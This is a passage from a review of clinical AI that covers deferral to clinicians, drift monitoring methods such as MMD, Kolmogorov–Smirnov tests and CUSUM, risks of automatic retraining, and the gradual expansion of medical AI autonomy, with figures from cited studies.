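*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, a 2026 case study of COVID-19, found a similar range on tabular data. Coverage ranged from 84% to nearly 100% on validation data, but from 12% to 100% on test data. Standard tests for distribution shift flagged every task, so they couldn't be used to tell which ones would fail badly. A method that keeps adjusting the cutoff restored average coverage but made the answers much less informative. For a deferral rule, that would mean many more referrals.

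### Predicting when the clinician will do better

Deferring an uncertain case gains little if clinicians find it just as hard as the model does. Some systems therefore learn when a clinician is more likely to be right than the model. The best-known is CoDoC, which researchers at Google and DeepMind published in its final form in 2023. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, list the three things CoDoC needs for each past case: the diagnostic model's confidence score, the clinician's reading, and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy. CoDoC doesn't use the image itself or require changes to the diagnostic model.

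CoDoC uses these records to estimate how often the model and the clinicians are right at each confidence score. Suppose that at a score of 0.02 the model is right 99% of the time and clinicians 97%, while at 0.4 the figures are 60% and 80%. CoDoC would accept the model's answer in the first case and defer to the clinicians in the second. Its designers also choose how much weight to give a missed disease compared with a false alarm. With few past cases, many thresholds can fit the records equally well, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores before comparing them.

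*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of the CoDoC paper, tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two people normally read each mammogram. CoDoC found as many cancers as the two readers, while recalls for more tests fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women. The average number of human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

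CoDoC was less useful for tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, where it improved three of five commercial systems. For the two most accurate systems, the researchers looked for the best possible rule based on confidence, allowing up to ten separate deferral ranges and fitting the rule to the test cases themselves. The resulting rule still hardly beat the AI alone, because the AI was at least as good a choice as the radiologists at almost every score.

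The English mammography model was less accurate on a new group of American women. CoDoC still beat both the model and the radiologists there, but only after retraining on local cases with known outcomes. All of this work used old records, and the researchers assumed that clinicians would read a deferred case as they had originally. CoDoC's only input is the confidence score, so it could not distinguish a confident mistake about a laser-scarred retina from any other confident answer.

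More recent results are mixed. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) tested learned deferral on 324 chest X-rays that several radiologists had read both with and without AI help. The AI alone was 92.0% accurate, unaided radiologists 91.9%, and radiologists with AI help 92.3%. A rule that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist reached only 92.0%. Adding the option of a radiologist with AI help raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38% of decisions deferred.

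That is a large gain, but the rule did equally well when its only input was the name of the finding, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart. Such a rule must make the same choice for every patient being checked for the same finding. It can learn that radiologists are better at one finding and the AI at another, but it can't identify an unusual patient. Sun and colleagues also had to pool the radiologists into a single average reader, because no radiologist had read enough of the images.

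### Clinical context as well as confidence

Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) argue in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* that confidence alone is a poor basis for deferral. They propose sending each case to the AI alone, a clinician alone, or a clinician with the AI's help. The choice would depend on confidence, the type of task, the patient's clinical context, how much harm a mistake would do, and the known weaknesses of both the AI and the clinicians.

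Their example is COBIx, software that examines biopsies from the large bowel, of which 30% to 40% are normal. Blurred slides and slides with the wrong tissue go straight to a pathologist. So do biopsies from transplant recipients, who can develop a rare condition that COBIx has not learned to recognise. If COBIx is confident that a biopsy is abnormal, a pathologist reviews it with the software's help. If COBIx isn't confident, a pathologist reviews it and may check the software's assessment.

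Under the proposed rule, COBIx could issue a report alone if it is confident that the biopsy is normal and the bowel also looked normal during the endoscopy, the camera examination in which the biopsy was taken. If the bowel looked abnormal, a pathologist would have to review the case, however confident COBIx is.

Unlike the transplant rule, the endoscopy check can catch mistakes that nobody foresaw. It works as long as the software and the endoscopy don't miss the same diseases. Endoscopy can miss microscopic colitis, for example, because the bowel usually looks normal. Jia and colleagues describe a possible workflow but report no trial of it. Three of them have ties to Histofy, a company that two of them co-founded.

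### A small budget of physicians' time

Physicians' answers about deferred cases can also improve later decisions. In *CHILD*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) designed a system that handles cases one at a time and may ask a physician about at most 5% of them. It starts with an ordinary OOD detector and keeps updating its estimate of the score that separates familiar cases from unfamiliar ones. It asks about cases that fall just on the familiar side, because the most dangerous mistake is to accept an unfamiliar case as familiar.

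CHILD stores the features of each case that a physician has reviewed. When a new case closely resembles a stored one, CHILD shifts the new case's score towards the physician's judgement of whether the stored case was familiar or unfamiliar. The underlying model doesn't change.

Across four sets of skin and tissue images, the average share of unfamiliar cases that passed as familiar fell from 73% to 60%, and the AUROC rose from 76% to 82%. The share fell from 51% to 22% on slides of bowel tissue, but only from 78% to 77% on slides of breast tissue. When CHILD asked about random cases but used the answers in the same way, the average share was 63%, so most of the improvement came from reusing the answers rather than from choosing which cases to ask about.

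The experiment used the datasets' labels in place of answers from physicians. The method should help most when the same kind of unfamiliar case recurs, such as images from a new camera. It can do little for the first patient with a rare condition unless that patient is one of the 5%.

### How clinicians handle what is left

Most studies of deferral assume that clinicians treat a deferred case as if there were no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, who decided how to treat patients with severe breathing problems. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and the AI gave a separate prediction for each condition. For one group of clinicians, the AI withheld its wrong predictions and displayed a message that it was deferring to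 them.

| On conditions the AI got wrong | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferral eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had all ticked a box saying they understood that it wasn't such a sign. Or the predictions they did see may have drawn their attention away from the condition that had none. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by only 2 points among those who had, so experience may help, although the study was too small to settle this.

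*OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites this result as evidence that deferral "does not remove error but relocates it". That slightly overstates the result, since clinicians did better with deferral than with wrong advice. The result also may not apply to a system like ChestLink, which leaves the whole X-ray to a radiologist instead of answering some questions and skipping others. However, the experiment gave deferral an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to ensure that the AI withheld every wrong prediction.

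Deferral also changes the mix of cases that clinicians see. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) applied three deferral methods to detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The condition appeared in only 3% of the training images. When the methods deferred about 10% of all cases, they deferred 38% to 48% of the collapsed lungs. This mostly benefits patients, because clinicians see far more cases of a rare and dangerous condition than they would if cases were deferred at random.

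The unusual mix of deferred cases may make people less accurate, though. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 members of the public to sort 150 deferred pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. People who saw equal numbers of each got 72% of the smooth ones right, but people whose pictures were 90% smooth got only 62% right. After a long run of the same answer, they seemed to grow suspicious and switch when they shouldn't have. Studies of airport security and breast screening have instead found that people miss whatever is rare. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger in doctors reading deferred scans, but telling them what mix to expect would probably help.

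An AI that defers uncertain cases to clinicians may remove a smaller share of their work than of their cases. Jia and colleagues point out that the cases an AI can clear are usually the ones clinicians finish fastest. If 600 of 1,000 cases are easy and take one minute each, and the other 400 take five minutes each, automating all the easy ones removes 60% of the cases but only 23% of the work. They also worry about trainees, who normally start with simple cases. Doctors who rarely see a normal biopsy may lose their sense of what normal looks like and begin to diagnose disease that isn't there.

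Too many referrals are also dangerous. Suppose a clinic's doctors can review 120 deferred cases a day, and the system defers 100 of the 1,000 it receives. If a new camera makes the model less sure and deferrals rise to 250, the queue grows by 130 cases a day. The clinic can let patients wait, hurry the reviews or lower the confidence threshold, which returns some deferred cases to the software just when its accuracy is most in doubt. Wundram and Baumgartner found that the number of referrals can be very sensitive to the threshold. In some of their models, a tiny change made the system defer every case.

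## Detecting gradual change after deployment

A gradual change in a clinic's patients may not cause the jump in deferrals that would alert staff, because every patient involved can be ordinary. Suppose 20% of patients are over 75 when the clinic installs a system, and a few years later the share is 40%. The training data included thousands of people over 75, so an OOD detector correctly passes each of them as familiar. But if the model is wrong about 8% of people over 75 and 3% of everyone else, its overall error rate has risen from 4% to 5%.

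Drift monitoring looks for such changes by comparing groups of cases instead of judging them one at a time. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, set out the usual pattern. A hospital keeps a reference set from a time when the model worked well and compares it with a recent window, such as the past two weeks. It calculates a measure of difference, δ, and raises an alarm if

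δ(reference, recent) > ε,

where ε is a threshold. The hospital can compare the model's inputs, its outputs or its accuracy.

Drift can occur even if the patients stay the same. US hospitals switched from ICD-9, a system of about 13,000 diagnosis codes, to ICD-10, which has about 68,000. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri et al., 2025) studied the records of more than 40,000 patients at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. The data fell into two clusters, one before the switch and one after it, even though the researchers had grouped the codes into broad chapters to make the two systems comparable. Models that predicted deaths in hospital also did worse across the switch.

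### Comparing inputs

A common test for inputs is maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. A neural network first turns each image or record into a list of numbers, z. A function called a kernel then scores how alike two cases are, from near 0 for very different cases to 1 for identical ones:

κ(z, z′) = e^(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ).

Here σ controls how quickly the similarity falls with distance. The test then combines three averages:

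MMD² = (average κ between two reference cases) + (average κ between two recent cases) − 2 × (average κ between a reference case and a recent case).

If both groups come from the same mix of patients, all three averages should be about equal and MMD² should be close to zero. Suppose they are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.58, which makes MMD² 0.06. To see whether chance could explain this, a computer pools all the cases, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates MMD², perhaps 1,000 times. If only 8 of these random splits give an MMD² of 0.06 or more, a difference this large would be unlikely without drift.

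The test needs a reference set and enough recent cases, but no diagnoses. Most of its delay is the time it takes to collect those cases. A hospital that takes 50 X-rays a day has 500 in ten days, but a clinic that takes 50 a week needs ten weeks.

### Comparing outputs

Outputs are easier to monitor, because the system has already produced them. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

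D = max over p of |F_reference(p) − F_recent(p)|,

where F(p) is the share of cases to which the model gave a probability of p or less. If 80% of reference patients had a predicted risk of 0.3 or less, and only 70% of recent patients do, D is at least 0.10. With 2,000 reference cases and 500 recent ones, chance alone would produce a gap above about 0.07 less than 5% of the time, so the test would detect this change. With only 100 recent cases the cutoff is about 0.14, and the test could miss it.

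Input and output tests detect different kinds of shift, as Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) found in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*. They created artificial shifts in chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs and counted how often each test detected them. The table shows the results for one set of chest X-rays, using 1,000 recent images. These results come from the researchers' reply to referees of the 2025 conference version.

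| Test | Change in how common pneumonia is | Change in the mix of men and women | Change of scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images (MMD) | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| Outputs (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | 100% | 5% | 75% |
| Both together | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |

The output test detected changes in the mix of men and women no more often than it would raise false alarms. Sex has little effect on a pneumonia model's scores, so they hardly change when more of the patients are men. For the same reason, the image test worked better when Roschewitz and colleagues summarised the images with networks trained on unlabelled images, which kept more of the details that the diagnostic model discards. One such network, trained only on everyday photographs, did as well as networks trained on medical images, and sometimes better.

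A statistically significant difference may not matter to patients. A test run every day at the usual 5% level will raise an alarm on about 18 days a year even without drift, and with enough data even a trivial change becomes significant. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a study of supply-chain models in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice. Missing a harmful change is worse than raising a false alarm. In a simulation described in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), the share of positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%, and none of the monitors that operated without labels gave a reliable signal.

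### Identifying the type of shift

Knowing that something has changed isn't enough to fix it, because the wrong repair can make a model worse. Adjusting a model's probabilities for a new prevalence, for example, can badly distort them if the real cause is a new scanner. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore developed a procedure for telling the causes apart without any new diagnoses:

1. Run the image test and the output test together. If they find no difference, stop.
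2. Use the model's outputs to estimate how common the disease is among recent patients.
3. Resample the reference set to match. If 10% of the reference patients have pneumonia and the estimate for recent patients is 20%, draw a new reference set in which 20% have it.
4. Repeat the image test. If the difference has gone, the cause was a prevalence shift.
5. If the difference remains, the images themselves have changed. Repeat the output test. If the outputs differed before the resampling and no longer do, prevalence has changed as well.

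With 500 recent images, the procedure correctly identified an average of 85% of prevalence shifts and 89% of scanner shifts. Mixed shifts were harder to identify, with an average of 85% even with 1,000 images and a range of 75% to 100% depending on the dataset and the kind of mixture.

A referee objected that a change in outputs could mean that the model performs poorly on the new images, not that disease has become more common. Roschewitz and colleagues replied that this is why they check the images as well as the outputs. That helps, but step 2 still relies on the model's own outputs, which may be unreliable after a change of scanner. The procedure also can't distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients, and it can't detect a concept shift, such as a new definition of sepsis, which can leave both the inputs and the outputs unchanged.

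### Tracking accuracy with a control chart

Accuracy is what a hospital most wants to know, but measuring it takes labels, meaning the patients' true diagnoses or outcomes. Once these arrive, a control chart can show whether errors are becoming more common. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) describes the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which is good at finding small, lasting changes:

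S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + x_i − μ₀ − k).

In this formula, x_i is the latest measurement, μ₀ is its normal average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, often half a standard deviation. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. A second sum tracks changes in the other direction.

In the clinic with more and more patients over 75, the error rate was normally 4%. If the clinic gets about 400 labels a week, chance alone makes the weekly rate vary with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, so k is 0.5. With h set at 4, the chart might look like this after the true rate has risen to 5%:

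| Week | Error rate | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | 0 |
| 2 | 5.1% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 4.9% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 5.6% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 4.4% | 2.0 |
| 6 | 5.5% | 3.0 |
| 7 | 5.3% | 3.8 |
| 8 | 5.4% | 4.7 (alarm) |

No single week looks alarming, so a clinic that reacted only to weeks more than three standard deviations above normal would take about 44 weeks on average to notice the rise. Raising h to 8 would cause fewer false alarms but roughly double the chart's delay. The number of labels matters even more. With only 100 labels a week, the standard deviation and k both double, so a rise of one percentage point adds almost nothing to the sum in an average week.

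Monitoring with the chart can start only when the labels arrive. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Labels took one to three days for a model that predicted transfers to intensive care, but two to eight weeks for one that supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics. In the simulation from *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, an accuracy monitor with instant labels raised an alarm soon after the decline began. With the delays typical of mental-health outcomes, which can take months or years, it raised none before the simulation ended.

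Tracking only AUROC can further delay detection, because AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients. If a model starts giving risks of 20% and 40% to patients whose true risks are 10% and 20%, the ranking is still right, but an alert set at 30% will now go off for the second patient. Kopanitsa found this kind of problem in the intensive-care model. In the first six months, the model's AUROC slipped only from 0.82 to 0.81, but its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88. The slope is 1 when predicted risks are spread out correctly and lower when they are too extreme. Later the AUROC fell to 0.78 and the slope to 0.71.

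Measuring calibration also requires labels, but counting missing and late inputs does not, and these were among the best warning signs. In all four systems, calibration tended to be worse when more inputs were missing at the time of prediction, for example because laboratory results hadn't come back. Changes in patient demographics had little connection with calibration. This is only an association in four systems at one organisation, but a hospital can count missing inputs immediately and at almost no cost.

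### Stable scores and changing patients

COVID-19 provided a natural test of whether accuracy scores reveal drift. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used a model designed to detect 14 findings and 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. The model's average AUROC hardly changed during the first wave, although radiologists could see obvious changes in the X-rays. A maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test on the images and the model's outputs together detected the change, but only after a delay.

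Averaging partly explains the stable AUROC. A drop in one finding can disappear in an average over 14, and in one of the researchers' artificial shifts, the average scores changed by less than 3% while scores for individual findings moved more. Monitoring each finding separately is more sensitive but noisier. A stable AUROC can also mean that the drift is harmless. Kore and colleagues mainly recommend using input tests to signal when to measure accuracy again.

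An input test can also show that an accuracy check is out of date. Suppose a model is wrong about 8% of men and 20% of women, and a hospital checks 90 men and 10 women every month because that was once its mix of patients. If nine in ten of its patients are now women, the true error rate is about 19%, but the monthly check will still measure about 9%.

The drift tests varied in sensitivity. The combined test detected a shift when the researchers made 5% of the sample extra patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected extra patients over 65 only when they made up 30%. With 500 images it never detected an increase in the share of men, and with 4,000 it did so only when extra men made up 40% of the sample. Roschewitz and colleagues detected shifts in the proportions of men and women 85% of the time with 250 recent images. The two research teams used different networks to summarise the images, which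 may explain much of the difference. A hospital should therefore test its own monitor on artificial shifts before relying on it.

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) covered 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Each day, the model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The monitor applied maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the model's outputs, so it needed no labels. A long window can dilute a short disturbance. The researchers found no significant shift when they compared the pandemic as a whole with the period before it, but when they moved a 14-day window through the same records, they found one in April 2020, during the first wave and lockdown.

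Some of the other shifts would have been hard to guess. The monitor found no shift when two hospitals upgraded their test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, but it did find shifts at another hospital, where doctors began ordering fewer BNP and D-dimer blood tests. The model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. Models transferred well from academic hospitals to community hospitals, but not the other way.

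### Monitoring with an ensemble

Another approach uses disagreement between models. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, describe a Stanford system that checks software for detecting brain bleeds on scans. Five other models with different designs read the same scan. If four agree with the main software, the agreement is 80%. A radiologist can look more closely when agreement is low, and a hospital could also plot average agreement on a control chart. The method works with commercial products because it needs only their answers.

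In tests on nearly 3,000 scans, warnings about low agreement helped consistently when the main software had reported a bleed. When it had reported no bleed, the warnings helped only modestly where bleeds were common, and false alarms often outweighed the benefit where bleeds were rare. This is a serious limitation for autonomous systems, which mostly act alone on negative results in groups where disease is rare.

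The ensemble's own mistakes tended to involve very faint bleeds and features that looked like bleeds, which are also hard for radiologists. If all six models miss the same faint bleed, their outputs will agree completely. Developers also need labelled scans to train the five extra models, and the ensemble's performance differed by sex, age and race. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring vendors to provide some form of monitoring as a condition of deployment.

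### When nobody reads the cleared cases

Kore and colleagues got their labels by running software on radiologists' reports, but no radiologist writes a report when a system like ChestLink signs off an X-ray as normal by itself. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that hospitals then also lose their usual audits of disagreements between readers, and that staff report too few problems with medical devices to make up for this. They suggest having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared X-rays.

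Without such a sample, a serious decline can be almost invisible. Suppose 60 of 1,000 patients with suspicious moles have cancer. A system refers 300 patients, including 54 of the 60, and only referred patients get a biopsy. The clinic's records will show 54 cancers, all flagged by the system, so its sensitivity appears to be 100% when it is 90%. If its true sensitivity then falls to 70%, the records will show 42 cancers. The apparent sensitivity will still be 100%, and the 12 additional missed cancers will look like a fall in the number of people with cancer.

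Statisticians call this verification bias, because the test's result decides who gets a definite diagnosis. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) treats it as one case of a wider problem, in which a system's own actions change the data used to judge it. The paper's main example is a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would return without extra care. Doctors give all 100 an early follow-up appointment, which prevents half of the returns. Only 15 come back, and the model looks half as accurate because the hospital acted on its advice.

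Feng and colleagues simulated several control charts for this situation. A chart that ignored the effect of treatment raised an alarm soonest when risk changed for all patients, partly because the follow-up appointments had already made the model look worse, but it could be among the slowest when risk changed for only some. The most sensitive charts checked whether predicted risks were too extreme within particular groups of patients. These charts still depend on the hospital having recorded everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, unless it assigns treatment at random.

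Weighting can correct for some missing labels. If doctors test only one in ten patients of a certain kind, each tested patient counts as ten. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) found in simulations that this recovers a model's true performance if the estimated chances of being tested are right. But weighting can't correct for a group in which nobody is tested, and an autonomous system creates such a group when nobody checks the patients it clears. Checking even a small random sample of them solves this, because every cleared patient then has some known chance of being checked.

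Autonomous systems also lose the information in clinicians' corrections. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes a monitor for AI software that drafts clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco. Vendors often update such software without announcing it. The monitor compared the drafts with clinicians' edits and detected a model update that had made the drafts shorter. Clinicians had begun to restructure the drafts less and delete less irrelevant material. If the notes had gone straight into patients' records, there would have been no edits to compare.

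A hospital could have a second AI judge the first one's work, but the judge can drift too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends regularly testing the judge on a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled. This can show that the judge has changed, but not whether it is still reliable for current patients, so clinicians also need to review new cases. These should include outputs that the judge accepted, since its instructions may omit the harm that matters.

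### Whether to retrain automatically

When a monitor detects harmful drift, one response is to retrain the model on recent patients, which software can do automatically. Leaving a model unchanged also has risks, since all four of Kopanitsa's systems got worse without any change to their software. In the Toronto study, Subasri and colleagues found that retraining in response to detected shifts worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule or keeping the original model through the pandemic. The best version updated the model every 120 days using the previous 60 days of data.

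The researchers got this result by replaying old records, in which they could look up who had died. Evidence from live systems is limited. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found few strong studies of monitoring in practice, and these were mostly from wealthy countries and disproportionately about radiology.

Guan and colleagues warn that retraining a model on new patients may also make it forget what it had learned about rare conditions or particular groups. If a hospital admits 50 patients a day, 60 days of data cover 3,000 patients. Only about three of them will have a condition that affects one in 1,000, so errors on those patients would barely affect the model's average score. The Toronto researchers saw forgetting and overfitting when they trained on recent data for too long. They also found that the model's performance at academic hospitals fell steadily as they fine-tuned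 it on more data from community hospitals.

Retraining can also make an autonomous system worse, because its past decisions can become its training data. In the mole example, after sensitivity fell to 70%, the system sent home 18 people with cancer. If the developer treats everyone the system cleared as healthy, those 18 cancers enter the new training set as harmless moles. The retrained model will learn to clear similar moles with more confidence, and a test that uses the same labels will show this as an improvement.

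These risks make fully automatic retraining hard to justify for a system whose decisions nobody checks. A safer response to an alarm is to investigate and collect new independent labels. If only prevalence has changed, adjusting the probabilities or the cut-off may be enough. If developers do retrain the model, they can reduce forgetting by mixing older cases into the training data or keeping parts of the model fixed. They can then run the new version silently alongside the old one and compare the two on recent patients and a stored set of rare cases.

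## How systems come to act more independently

Running a new version silently beside the old one shows whether it does the same job better, but not whether the software should have a larger role. Sometimes people test a larger role before granting it, so the expansion is based on evidence. In autonomy creep, the role expands beyond what the evidence supports, what people have approved, or both.

The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening is an example of earned expansion. Sánchez (2026) recounts in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the standard reading by two people. An interim check on the first 80,033 women found that AI support had cut the reading workload by 44% without reducing cancer detection. In the full trial, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for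 standard reading. To check whether other cancers were being missed, the researchers also counted those that surfaced between screening rounds, and found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The trial didn't measure deaths, and clinicians still made the final decisions, so it justifies reducing human reading but not eliminating it.

Creep is harder to see, because often nobody makes a single decision to expand the role. It can happen in at least five ways.

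### Permission ahead of evidence

Clinical AI systems gain independence most visibly through formal steps that rest on thin evidence, as in Utah's prescription pilot. The state lets an AI agent from Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes, hypertension and depression. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), Utah's Department of Commerce was impressed by a July 2025 company study in which Doctronic's system reached the same diagnosis as human clinicians in four out of five urgent-care telehealth cases and its treatment plan agreed with theirs in 99%.

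A system that diagnoses urgent-care patients well could still be poor at renewing prescriptions. In urgent care, it has to find the cause of a new complaint. For a renewal, the diagnosis is usually known, and the system has to detect whether anything has made the drug unsafe or useless since the last prescription, such as failing kidneys or a second drug that interacts with it. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that evidence from before the launch is limited, and that there were no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's own findings.

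Physicians check the first renewals, but a small number of clean results rules out only high error rates. If n cases contain no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could plausibly be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit at 95% confidence). For 250 clean cases, that is 1.2%, or 12 serious errors per 1,000 renewals.

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, thinks most of the drugs in Utah's prescription renewal pilot are low-risk but warns about scope creep. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), she describes a pattern in which people agree to one use of AI and soon end up with "a much larger presence of AI in healthcare than we originally envisioned". Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* quotes her comparing the pilot to the camel's nose in the tent.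 By June 2026, Utah had approved a second company, and Doctronic was in talks with two more states.

Part of the worry is that a second state can cite the first state's permission as precedent, and a lack of reported harm may look like evidence of safety even if nobody has looked for harm. Fast growth isn't necessarily creep, since other states would be right to rely on the pilot if it produced good data. A dated list of permissions, with the results available when each was granted, would show the difference. If the permissions multiply while the results stay the same, the system's role is expanding faster than the evidence supports.

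### New patients under an old permission

A system's role can also grow without new permission. This usually starts when a clinic or a single user has a tool approved for one purpose and a patient it might help in some other way. With a language model, the user can change the purpose by writing one sentence. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* gives a hypothetical example in which one doctor asks a model to check an X-ray for suspected lung cancer, and another asks it to rule out a lung abscess using the patient's notes. The second prompt may give the system a new intended use, even though nobody has changed the software or applied to a regulator.

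Health professionals disagree about whether it is acceptable to use AI outside its designed purpose. In a pilot survey, *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, some feared that keeping strictly to that purpose would stifle innovation, and one pointed out that doctors prescribe diabetes drugs for weight loss. Others wanted to keep to uses that had probably been evaluated. The comparison with drugs is weaker for autonomous systems, because a doctor who prescribes off-label decides for one patient, while an autonomous system that a clinic applies to a new group acts on everyone in it.

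To spot this kind of creep, a hospital needs a written statement of the system's limits. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* recommends that researchers state what a system does, for whom, in what setting, and which decisions people may and may not base on its output. *SMART*, a format for documenting clinical AI, gives a specific example for a model that predicts flare-ups of the lung disease COPD. The model is for hospital outpatients aged 40 or over with a confirmed diagnosis and at least 12 months of records, and not for diagnosing COPD.

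Age, diagnosis and length of record are in the hospital's database, so software could count every month how many patients fall outside these limits. A rise from 1% to 15% would reveal creep before anyone measured the model's accuracy. A language model is harder to check this way because somebody would have to sort through the prompts.

Accuracy can clearly drop when the patients change, but nobody knows how often clinics apply a permission granted for earlier patients to new kinds of patients. The claim that systems come to act more independently in this way therefore still rests mostly on reasoning.

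### Review in name only

A system that needs a doctor's signature is autonomous in practice if the doctor signs whatever it produces. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the legal distinction between informing a clinical decision and driving it depends on the software's intended purpose, while its real influence depends on how people behave. Intended purpose and real influence differ at the Lithuanian clinic that uses ChestLink, where the radiologist signs too late to affect the decision.

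Even attentive reviewers often accept wrong advice, a tendency called automation bias. Some of the best evidence comes from *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They worked through six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

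The physicians who got the flawed suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, it would have been about 28 points in those cases. Using the suggestions was optional, but about 70% of participants consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial showed that the physicians' training wasn't enough, but it can't show whether training helps because it had no untrained physicians for comparison.

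Sánchez also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. The size of the drop probably doesn't carry over to ordinary practice, where products make far fewer mistakes and patients are at risk.

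Another small study is more directly relevant to systems that clear patients, because it tested how well people found cancers that the AI had missed. Ten NHS breast-screening readers detected a median of 71% of these cancers unaided but only 39% when using the AI. The absence of a warning apparently made them less likely to find a cancer.

Showing the software's reasons may not help much. In an earlier study by Jabbour's team, clinicians who saw systematically biased predictions were 61.7% accurate, and those who also saw explanations were 63.9% accurate, a difference that could have been chance, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Reliability signals did better in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial of 72 physicians. Three of the six suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1 contained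 planted errors. Physicians scored 7.6 points higher if they also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. However, other models may find planted errors easier to spot than mistakes they would make themselves, and a green light on such a mistake could make matters worse.

These experiments show that wrong advice misleads reviewers, but they don't show that reviewers check less carefully over months or years, as creep would require. *The final biological component*, a 2026 editorial, argues that something like this is happening in radiology. It uses the term "mechanistic drift" for radiologists gradually coming to see their work in terms that suit machines, such as speed, standard reports and agreement with the software. It attributes the drift to productivity targets and fear of lawsuits, which predate modern AI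 by decades. It warns that radiologists could end up providing only "procedural ratification" of decisions made elsewhere, but acknowledges that existing research doesn't establish that AI directly erodes professional identity.

*When Silence Signals Safety* similarly argues that if software withholds alerts it classifies as unimportant, pharmacists may come to treat the lack of an alert as proof that a prescription is right. Current research isn't enough to establish whether this happens. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that most used short-term measures of task performance, while few tested accountability or patient safety.

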